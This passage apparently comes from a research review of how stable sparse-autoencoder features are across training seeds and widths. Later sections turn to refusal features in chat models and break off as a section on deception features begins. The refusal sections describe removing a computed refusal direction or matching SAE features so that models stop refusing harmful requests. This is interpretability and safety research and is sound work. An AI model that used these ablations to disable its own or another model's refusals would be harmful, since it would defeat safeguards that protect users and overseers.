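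Language models provide some indirect evidence. Lim and colleagues found a median activation correlation of 0.90 between stable matched features in Pythia-70m. If the activation cosine is also about 0.90 and the features are equally strong, their decoder cosine must be at least 0.97 to keep the layer error within Li's limit. Some features that count as stable at the usual threshold would probably fall below 0.97.

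According to Li, *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) matches features between layers of a language model and checks each match by replacing one feature with the other. This tests whether a feature continues from one layer to the next, not whether it recurs under a new seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous manuscript on matching features across seeds, *Benchmarking Cross-Seed Feature Correspondence in Sparse Autoencoders*.

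For a refusal feature, the equivalent of Li's test would be to ablate the feature and its match on the same prompts and compare how each ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities. Li's output test took about one second per pair at DINOv2 layer 6. A large language model would take longer, but someone interested in one feature needs to test only a few pairs, so computing time should not be an obstacle.

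The choice of prompts and limit would need more care. Li's error adds up the squared differences over all images, so images with large effects dominate the total. In the DINOv2 pair whose layer and output errors disagreed, ten of the 250 images in the third set accounted for 45% of the total squared difference. A match for a "refusal" feature could similarly pass on average but have a different effect on a rare kind of harmful request. A match with half the effect can also pass, so removing the original feature might stop a model from refusing while removing the match might not.

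## Training methods that make features agree, and what agreement shows

The differences between seeds may result from flaws in how people train SAEs, in which case better training could remove them. Song and colleagues take this view and argue that researchers should measure how well separately trained SAEs agree, report this alongside reconstruction error, and prefer training methods that increase agreement.

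### The case for consistency

Their reasons are mostly practical. Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, and the labels carry over to a new SAE only if the features do. Other researchers can replicate a finding about a feature only if their own SAE contains it. If a company publishes features but not the private data behind them, outsiders cannot check the features against the data, so recurrence across runs is one of the few kinds of evidence they have. Song and colleagues accept exploring a model with a single SAE, but they want claims about causation or safety to rest on features whose stability has been measured.

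Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two SAEs with F features each and decoder directions a and b, it is

PW-MCC = (1/F) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum is over the pairs in a one-to-one matching, and the maximum is over all such matchings. In the matching example from the first section, the best pairing had cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a PW-MCC of 0.60. A score of 1 means the two SAEs have the same directions, apart from their order, length and sign.

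Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC, which measures agreement between seeds, on artificial data with 16 random directions in eight dimensions, three of them active in each sample. TopK SAEs whose width and sparsity matched the data recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. PW-MCC followed the same trend as agreement with the true directions, so they propose it as a stand-in for accuracy on real data, where the true features are unknown. But two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions score roughly 0.6 with each other, so the standard SAEs did hardly better than chance.

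*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found only three with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real SAEs, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were common ones.

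For their test on a language model, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. The TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This figure is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, because it is an average cosine and theirs are shares of features above a threshold. If a third of the features matched perfectly and the rest had cosines just below a threshold of 0.7, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, and for each type of SAE they chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC, so an SAE tuned for reconstruction might well score lower.

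Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This may be partly because the standard SAEs of Song and colleagues had more features that rarely fired and contributed little to the average. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, do not resolve the disagreement but point out that such comparisons depend on which features are counted.

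Feature pairs with similar directions tended to have similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

Rare features agreed less well. The 127 rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches. The 33 most common, which fired over 26,700 times per million, averaged 0.96. An experiment on artificial data may explain why. Song and colleagues grouped the true features into clusters of unequal frequency. The number of SAE features per cluster grew with the cluster's frequency to the power of about 1.4, so a cluster half as common got only 38% as many. An SAE can therefore have a high average score even if its feature for a rare safety concept is inconsistent or missing.

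### When only one solution exists

Two runs are certain to agree only if the SAE is identifiable, meaning that a single set of features is best. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that interpretability researchers often use "identifiable" to mean that an SAE recovers a model's true features, which nobody can check without already knowing them. The paper's own definition requires only that, with unlimited data, any two runs produce nearly the same decoder directions and activations, apart from the features' order and sign.

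Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the conditions of the uniqueness theorem described earlier: exactly k active features, perfect reconstruction, and the spark condition, which means that no two different combinations of k features produce the same activation. They derive the spark condition from a simpler property: when an activation is built from k features, the encoder returns exactly the values used to build it. If two combinations f and f′ produced the same activation, the encoder would have to return both for a single input, so f and f′ must be equal.

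Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. They don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and their encoders are trained only on activations that the language model produces, not on every combination of k features.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with identical decoder directions can still have different activations. For example, an SAE might have three features in a plane that point east, north and north-east, with at most two active at once. It can reach the point two units east and one unit north by activating east at 2 and north at 1, or east at 1 and north-east at 1.41. Two SAEs with these directions could each use a different combination. Their PW-MCC would be 1, but only one would activate its north feature at this point.

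To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues propose a condition on the features that the data actually activates. Take any two inputs and all the features active on either. For every combination z of those features, the decoder D must roughly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

A small δ means these features are nearly at right angles. In the example, subtracting one solution from the other gives z = (1, 1, −1.41), for which ‖z‖² is 4 but Dz is zero, so the condition fails. Nelson and colleagues prove that activations are nearly identifiable if the condition holds and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Their condition is easy to measure on a trained SAE, unlike the spark condition, which covers every possible combination. They also report that a modified TopK SAE, whose features can take negative values, is more stable than the standard version and reconstructs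 better.

### Constraining the weights

Penalising large weights is a common remedy for a problem with too many solutions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights. The decoder directions in its language-model SAEs have a fixed length of one, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

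With TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, the penalty raised the share of features that met the strict definition across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. These percentages exclude the features the penalty eliminated. At 40 active features per token, about 1,700 of 16,384 survived. Since 35% of 1,700 is about 600 and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, the number of shared features may have grown much less than the percentage did. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from a smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

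The steering success rate also rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, the researchers left 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE out of the test because they had no valid label. If all 115 had failed, the rate would have been 8%.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead constrains the relation between encoder and decoder. Apart from constants, a feature with encoder row e and decoder direction d adds (e·x)d to the reconstruction of an input x. If the input is d itself, the feature reconstructs it exactly only when e·d = 1. In ordinary SAEs, e·d is near 1 for many features but near 0 for a substantial fraction. Features with a higher e·d were more likely to have a close match in another SAE (correlation 0.65) and had somewhat better labels (correlation 0.32).

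Aligned training fixes the product at 1 for every feature. It learns a free vector a and computes the encoder row from it:

e = a + d(1 − a·d)/‖d‖²

For example, if d = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.5), then e = (1, 0.5). The method adds no settings and almost no computation. In ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features, it reduced the share of features that never fire from about 20% to nearly zero and improved reconstruction. In TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, it made the decoder directions of different seeds more similar throughout training. On one test of removing a misleading correlation, ordinary training did slightly better on Gemma when few features were active.

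The gain in stability is hard to interpret for two reasons. Part of it could come from having fewer features that never fire, since these tend to stay near their random starting directions and lower the average similarity. Also, most of the SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, and longer training raises agreement anyway, so aligned SAEs might just reach the same agreement sooner. The correlations in ordinary SAEs cannot resolve this uncertainty, because once every feature has a product of 1, the product no longer distinguishes good features from bad ones.

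### Ordering and pooling features

In the Matryoshka SAE described earlier, features within each nested group can be reordered without changing the loss. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, fix the order by treating every position as a group boundary. Their loss averages the reconstruction error from the first feature alone, the first two, the first three, and so on. Putting the most useful features first lowers the error for the largest number of groups. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency if the spark condition holds and the features differ in frequency.

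On artificial data with 100 true features, the ordered SAEs' features had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction, so Wang and colleagues compared SAEs at similar loss. The ordered SAEs were more consistent than Matryoshka SAEs among the first 1,024 of 4,096 features but less consistent over the whole dictionary, with the advantage reversing somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 features. If frequency largely determines the order, a rare safety feature would come late, where ordering did not help.

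Another approach is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of their GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks, whereas an SAE built from the features that reappeared least often reconstructed activations much worse. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to fill most of the dictionary with stable features.

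This method still requires training the source SAEs. The selection also excludes useful features that seldom reappear, and removing duplicates can discard real distinctions. Gerasimov and colleagues set the limit at a cosine of 0.7, so the "blue" and "blue square" features from the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.71, could not both stay in the pool.

### Archetypal SAEs and their shared start

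Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, seemed to offer a more direct solution. The method clusters the activations and requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with no negative weights. A relaxed version allows limited deviation from these averages. Fel and colleagues reported much better agreement between runs and attributed it to the constraint on decoder directions.

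Brzozowski and Chung dispute the explanation. In the public code, each decoder direction starts exactly at one of the centres, and every run uses the same centres, so any two runs have identical decoders before training begins. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two SAEs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where SAEs that started apart become more similar during training. Runs that start with identical decoders can show stability without any stabilisation.

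To separate the constraint from the start, they trained SAEs on image data and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distances below are one minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement:

| SAE | Distance, images | Variance explained, images | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
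| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

When initialized identically, ordinary SAEs agreed more closely than archetypal ones and reconstructed activations better. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random initializations. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and to about 0.17 for ordinary ones, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

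Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the measurement. If all activations share a large average component, the cosines between their cluster centres are high even when the centres differ in other ways. In Pythia, the average cosine between centres was 0.36 before subtracting the average activation and almost zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues describe a standardisation step that would have removed this component, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

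Brzozowski and Chung tested only one image category and one layer of one language model, did not search for better settings, and are promoting a rival method. But the code makes the runs start identically, so the original comparison could not have shown that independent archetypal SAEs converge. The constraint may still be useful because it ties every direction to typical data points.

### Random directions that agree perfectly

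A shared initialization can produce agreement even when the decoders learn nothing. Suppose we give two SAEs the same random decoder directions and train only the encoders. Their PW-MCC will be 1, and every feature will have a match at any threshold.

Such an SAE can be surprisingly good. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with frozen random parts on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 features and 500 million tokens. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token:

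| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best single feature, and guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing the other facts it gives about Paris. The soft-frozen SAE's labels also scored almost as well as the fully trained SAE's, at 0.88 versus 0.90.

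Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these standard scores cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They say they are criticizing current evaluations, not rejecting SAEs. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were still significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of concept detection and editing. No single frozen version came close to them on every measure, because the one that did best at concept detection was much worse at editing.

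The soft-frozen decoder also has room to learn something about the model, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tried a limit of 0.95, which reduces that maximum to 0.31. Concept detection fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. Two SAEs with this limit and the same start must match on every feature, because each direction can move by at most about 18 degrees. The two copies are then at most about 36 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.80.

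If the random directions came from different seeds, though, essentially none would match. Frozen random directions therefore fail the test of agreement between SAEs that started independently, even when they score respectably on the standard evaluations. The SAEs on a random GPT-2 had few stable features, which also suggests that this agreement reflects something the language model has learned.

### What independent errors add

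In a 1981 essay on robustness, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt argued that we have more reason to believe a result when several independent methods lead to it. Someone who sees and touches a table has better evidence that it is there than someone who only sees it, because an optical illusion would not normally fool the sense of touch. This extra support depends on the methods being able to fail separately, since methods that share a source of error can agree on something false.

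Wimsatt's example of such illusory robustness comes from evolutionary biology. Many mathematical models had predicted that natural selection between whole groups of animals would have little effect. The biologist Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the number of models suggested.

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing a certain false feature through an error of its own, and there is also a 5% chance that a flaw common to all runs produces it everywhere. The chance that n runs all contain the false feature is

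0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

This figure is 14.5% for one run, 6.0% for two and 5.1% for three, and adding more runs never brings it below 5%. The percentages are invented, but any flaw shared across runs sets a similar lower limit.

SAEs that differ only in their seed share their loss, architecture, width and training text, and often the order of that text. Agreement between them can rule out that a feature is an accident of the starting weights, but the feature could still come from a bias in something they share. In the earlier example of the coloured shapes, SAEs from many seeds could all learn the same nine merged features and miss that the network represents colour and shape separately.

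In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs trained from different seeds shared some of their errors. Ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true features. Both kinds of Matryoshka SAE tested also agreed more across seeds than with the true features. Independent errors would typically have made two SAEs less similar to each other than to the true features. The ordered SAEs fit that pattern, with a cosine of 0.81 with the true features and 0.66 with each other. Independent errors would give 0.81 squared, which is almost exactly 0.66.

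This makes agreement a questionable stand-in for accuracy. Song and colleagues found that PW-MCC was a practical lower bound on accuracy in their experiments, but in Wang and colleagues' data it would have overstated the accuracy of three of the four types of SAE.

Agreement between SAEs would be stronger evidence if they differed in more than their seed. Wang and colleagues also compared features from SAEs trained on two text collections, the Pile and Dolma, which removes one shared source of error. Changing the architecture or width removes others. But every SAE still assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. A linear probe does not assume this sparsity, so if it found the same direction as an SAE, that would be stronger evidence than agreement with another seed. The two would still share errors if the same unrepresentative examples of deception were used to train the probe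 and label the feature.

### When a feature fails to recur

When training runs share biases, a feature's recurrence is weaker evidence that it is real, but its absence from a new run still counts against it. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering the true features, because two dictionaries that differ substantially cannot both be completely correct. Suppose a real feature has a 90% chance of reappearing in a new SAE and an artefact, because of shared biases, has an 80% chance. Finding the feature again then multiplies the odds that it is real by only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8), while failing to find it halves them (0.1/0.2).

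The argument is much weaker for rare concepts, because real features for them may not reappear reliably either. If a real feature had a 30% chance of reappearing and an artefact 20%, a failure to reappear would multiply the odds that the feature is real by only 0.88 (0.7/0.8), which is hardly any evidence. The low agreement among rare features in Pythia and the poor recovery of rare features in artificial data suggest that this could easily be true of a safety feature.

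SAEs can also disagree even when they have found all the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with only 80 true ones. The 80 best-matching features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the PW-MCC between seeds was only 0.77. With twice as many features as it needed, each SAE could represent some true features in several equally good ways, and SAEs trained from different seeds represented them differently.

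The reply also has less force when individual features don't recur but the subspace they span does, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. An unstable "deception" feature in such a subspace would be a poor candidate for a separate unit of the model, but the model could still use the subspace to represent deception. Testing this would require intervening on the whole subspace, because removing a single direction could leave most of the information about deception in place.

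## Refusal features

Researchers can usually check an SAE's "deception" feature only against other SAEs, which may share its errors. They can also check a refusal feature against a direction that controls refusal, which they can compute from a chat model's activations without training an SAE.

### A direction computed without an SAE

Arditi and colleagues described this refusal direction in 2024, and Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, give the calculation. They run a set of harmful and a set of harmless instructions through a chat model. At one layer, they record the activation on the last token before the answer, when the model has read the whole request but written nothing. They then average over each set and subtract:

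r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Whatever the two sets share on average, such as the chat formatting, cancels out. According to Galichin and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from the activations stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

Calculating r involves no random starting weights and no dictionary, so anyone who uses the same model, prompts, layer and token gets the same vector. Features from any SAE can therefore be compared with it. If a feature's decoder direction has a cosine of c with r, even the best scaling of that direction leaves 1 − c² of r's squared length unexplained. That is about half at the usual matching threshold of 0.7 and about 10% at 0.95. The same formula applies to the best weighted sum of several features.

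The direction r still depends on the prompts used to estimate it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated directions from 32 prompts of each kind. Where they had enough data, they repeated this on separate sets of prompts, and they describe the directions as stable. A more serious problem is that the requests chat models refuse are mostly the harmful ones, so r may mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which several independent directions could each control refusal, so r is not the only direction that works. Comparing an SAE with r therefore tests whether the SAE has captured something with a known effect, but not whether it has found everything the model uses to refuse.

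### Web text or chats

Connor Kissane and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 on the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two ReLU SAEs on the residual stream near the middle of the model, each with 32,768 features, using 400 million tokens and the same settings for both. One was trained on the Pile, which stood in for web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They put the Pile passages in the model's chat format too, so formatting alone could not explain a difference.

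By the usual measure, each SAE was slightly better on its own kind of text:

| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81% | 74% |
| Web text | 75% | 81% |

The difference was much larger for refusal. In an SAE's reconstruction, Dz + c, the constants c cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. The SAE's version of the refusal direction is therefore

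r̂ = D(mean z on harmful − mean z on harmless)

Each feature contributes its decoder direction to the reconstruction of the refusal direction r, weighted by how much more the feature fires on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues took the features with the largest weights and refitted those weights to approximate r as closely as possible. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate r better than one feature of the chat SAE did.

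They also looked at the passages that activated the top three features of each SAE:

| Chat SAE | Weight | Web-text SAE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a harmful request, just before a refusal | 1.55 | Chat-format tokens, often at the end of an answer | 1.18 |
| The same, often with sexual content | 0.92 | Line breaks and some chat-format tokens, often in text about chemistry | 0.99 |
| End of a harmless request | −0.79 | End of a harmless request | −0.84 |

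The feature in the last row may have recurred despite the different training text, but the only evidence is the two descriptions, which come from what Kissane and colleagues call shallow investigations.

The web-text SAE's closest feature to r responded to harm, often firing on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared in the request. The chat SAE's closest feature fired mostly at the end of a harmful request. A news report could easily trigger a refusal detector based on the web-text feature. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's feature reduced refusals more than removing the web-text SAE's feature, and slightly more than removing r itself. The test counted only refusals, and apart from reading some of the answers, Kissane and colleagues did not check how else the removal affected the model.

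They suspect that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a feature for them. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 32,768 live features has a 50% chance of learning a concept that appears about once in 33,000 tokens. If they are right, a much wider SAE trained on web text might also learn a refusal feature.

Another possible explanation was that the SAE needs activations from a model that has learned to refuse. To test this, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on activations from the base model, Qwen before chat training, and compared them with the same r from the chat model. The base-model SAE trained on chats came closer to r than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the training text mattered more than the version of the model.

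Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, and did not vary the seed or the width. Three SAEs trained on chat data (the original, one for the base model, and one trained only on users' instructions) beat the web-text SAE, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the overall result. But we can't tell whether the feature that fires before a refusal would appear again in a second chat SAE. Training with another seed might split it into two features, or merge it with the similar feature for sexual content.

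The training text can also affect how well seeds agree. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compared SAEs trained on existing datasets with SAEs trained on what it calls faithful datasets, which do not rely on outside text. Stability across seeds differed visibly between the instruction datasets and the faithful ones, but less between web text and the faithful ones. Comparing how reliably each dataset produces a refusal feature therefore requires more than one seed per dataset.

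### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the recognition of harm from refusal. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B using SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Other researchers had trained these SAEs on the base models, and Yeo and colleagues did not retrain them. The Gemma SAEs had 32 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and the Llama SAEs had 8 times as many.

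The researchers started with the features closest to the refusal direction and estimated, for each of seven categories of harmful request, which of these most influenced whether the model began to refuse. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers called these refusal features, and called those found in only some categories harm features.

Weakening the refusal features reduced refusals in all seven categories, and by more than weakening the harm features did. The harm features seem to act earlier. Suppressing them lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets with a hundred times as many features lowered it by only 5% and 19%.

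Rewording a harmful request to look innocent had a similar effect. When the model complied with the reworded request, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than on a plainly worded version. When the model still refused, they were only 18% and 10% less active. A classifier using only these few features also performed better on such rewordings than one using the full activations, scoring 0.85 against 0.52 in Gemma. The features may therefore have an advantage over the full activations for monitoring.

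The distinction between harm and refusal could still depend on the width of the SAE. Suppose a wider SAE split one general refusal feature into separate features for refusing requests about drugs, violence and fraud. None of these would appear in every category, so the same procedure would classify them as harm features. The features' agreement with the refusal direction r is also partly a result of the pre-selection, since Yeo and colleagues considered only features that pointed roughly the same way as r.

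Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) got very different numbers in a related study of the same two models, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They searched for features whose removal mattered for any of 861 harmful prompts, and found 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama across all the prompts. Most had labels about punctuation or programming, so either the labels were poor or the search also picked up features with no special connection to refusal. They ran part of the search with three random seeds and kept only the features that came up each time. The seeds affected the search, not the SAEs, which were again public ones.

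They also found that 1,656 of the Gemma features and 77 of the Llama features were inactive on the prompts for which they supposedly mattered. The intervention failed much more often when it left these features out, probably because they become active when other features are removed and take over their role. This complicates any test of whether two refusal features have the same effect, because removing one feature at a time may do little if others can compensate.

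### Old features with a new role

Base models mostly lack the trained refusals of chat models, so a refusal feature in a base-model SAE needs some explanation. Galichin and colleagues propose that chat training changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. To test this on refusal, they trained one TopK SAE with 65,536 features on layer 15 of the base version of Gemma-2-2B, using 2 billion tokens of web text. They then applied this SAE to both the base and chat models.

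In each model, they looked for the features that fired more strongly on harmful than on harmless prompts. Only 5 of the top 64 were the same in both. The weighted sums of these features came closer to r when the features were chosen in the chat model:

| Number of features | Cosine with r, chosen in the base model | Cosine with r, chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
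| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Removing the sum of the 64 chat-model features affected refusal about as much as removing r, even though a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of r's squared length unexplained. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, compared with a fall to about 70% when the base-model sum was removed. Adding the chat-model sum made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts, while adding the base-model sum almost never caused a refusal.

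The study used the same SAE, with the same weights, on both models, but different features responded to the same harmful prompts. A label based on web text in the base model may be wrong for the chat model. This would be easy to overlook, because the study's SAEs reconstructed the activations of chat models on chats only about 7% to 8% worse than those of base models on web text.

The low cosine of the top feature fits what Kissane and colleagues found with web text. This SAE was twice as wide as theirs and was trained on five times as many tokens, but no small group of the selected features came close to r. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, since the model and the type of SAE also differed. The selection may also have missed a better feature, because features were ranked by activation rather than by similarity to r. Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on chats to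 measure reconstruction, but they used only the web-text SAE for refusal.

### Different directions with similar effects

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as an incomplete question or a task they can't do. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of prompts. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles, so most pairs fall below the usual threshold of 0.7. But adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

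Directions that have similar effects when added can have different effects when removed. When researchers removed the direction for harmful requests, the model almost stopped refusing those requests, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete requests and requests that needed abilities it lacked.

For Gemma, Joad and colleagues used public SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on three layers of the chat model. They ranked features by how much more often they fired before a refusal than before a normal answer, and averaged the decoder directions of the top ten. Adding this average also made the model refuse, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. Results were unstable with fewer than about ten features. In Llama, features chosen for requests to assist with crime raised refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to 98%, but refusals of harmful prompts only from 50% to 59%,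 so the intervention is very unlikely to have strengthened a feature specific to refusing harmful requests.

The contributions of the top Gemma features had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the refusal direction of their group. This is much higher than the 0.51 that Galichin and colleagues reached with 64 features. Training the SAE on a chat model may have helped, but Joad and colleagues also used a larger model and weighted the features separately for each prompt, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

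Joad and colleagues conclude that the 11 groups share a core of refusal features. For each group they listed the 1,000 top-ranked features, and on the earliest of the three layers 591 features appeared in all 11 lists. That is far more than chance would produce, but the number is hard to interpret because ten of the groups used the same harmless prompts for comparison, which makes their lists more alike. A list of 1,000 is also very long for a single token position. If fewer than 1,000 features fired more often before refusals, the rest of the list would be unrelated to refusal. Since all 11 lists came from one SAE, the overlap is evidence that the core persists across prompts, but it doesn't show whether the core persists across SAEs.

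Refusals of questions that a model can't answer show a similar pattern. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) estimated three directions for these refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, one with a linear probe, one from a feature of a public SAE, and one by optimising directly for the effect. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16). Steering along any of them made the model begin its response like a refusal, usually with "As", on most of the questions it had previously answered wrongly.

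Only about a third of these openings led to an actual refusal. The share was the same when Kazei made the model start with the same words without changing its activations. The three directions may therefore agree because each triggers the same first words, after which the model continues as it would without steering. Many refusal tests only look for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so researchers could easily mistake this agreement for a shared mechanism.

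Quite different directions can have similar effects on refusal, so a refusal feature with no match above 0.7 in a second SAE may still have a counterpart there with the same effect. Finding it would require an intervention. The opposite mismatch occurred in Li's vision models, where features with similar directions often had different effects.

### Whether anyone has varied the SAE

The SAEs behind the results on harmful requests differ in almost every respect:

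| Study | Model | Features in each SAE | Features that represented refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 32,768 | 1 with chats; over 32 to do better with web text |
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | 32 and 8 times the activation's dimensions | 7 and 10 common to all categories |
| Galichin and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 32 to 64 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | about 10 |

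The last column can't show how the number of refusal features depends on width, because each study used its own criterion for a good enough set of features. None of the four studies compared SAEs that differed only in seed or only in width.

Searches of arXiv found no study that retrains SAEs and follows a refusal feature, or several kinds of safety feature at once, across seeds or widths. The searches did not cover forums or other websites, so such a study may exist.

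Some of the SAEs needed to test the effect of dictionary size already exist. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues suggested repeating their measurements on the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to about a million features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. They also found features that can steer Qwen3 models towards refusal, although they trained the SAEs on educational web pages.

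This does not necessarily contradict the finding that SAEs trained on web text learn poor refusal features. He and colleagues chose features that fired on the words of a refusal, whereas the refusal direction is computed from activations just before the answer. An SAE could learn a feature for apologies from web pages. Their test also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a feature that only makes apologies more likely would score well.

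*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) did vary SAE width, but it used tiny SAEs that split up steering vectors, the directions researchers add to change a model's behaviour. The main experiments used 16 dimensions. With more dimensions, the SAEs produced more directions and finer concepts, while the results of a standard matrix decomposition barely changed. If refusal behaves like the other concepts, a wider SAE would probably divide it further.

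The evidence is much stronger for refusal directions than for any single refusal feature. Several teams have computed refusal directions in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models from different prompts, and adding or removing these directions changed how often the models refused. Whether one feature captures refusal depends on the SAE, especially on whether its training data included chats. How much the seed and width matter is still unknown. Anyone who relies on a "refusal" feature can at least compare it with the refusal direction r, which requires a few dozen prompts but no new SAE.

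## Deception features

Deception is harder to test than refusal because researchers must first establish that a statement is false and that the model had the information needed to identify it as false. Much of the evidence on "deception" features therefore comes from their labels and from steering experiments on a single SAE.

### Four features in Claude 3 Sonnet

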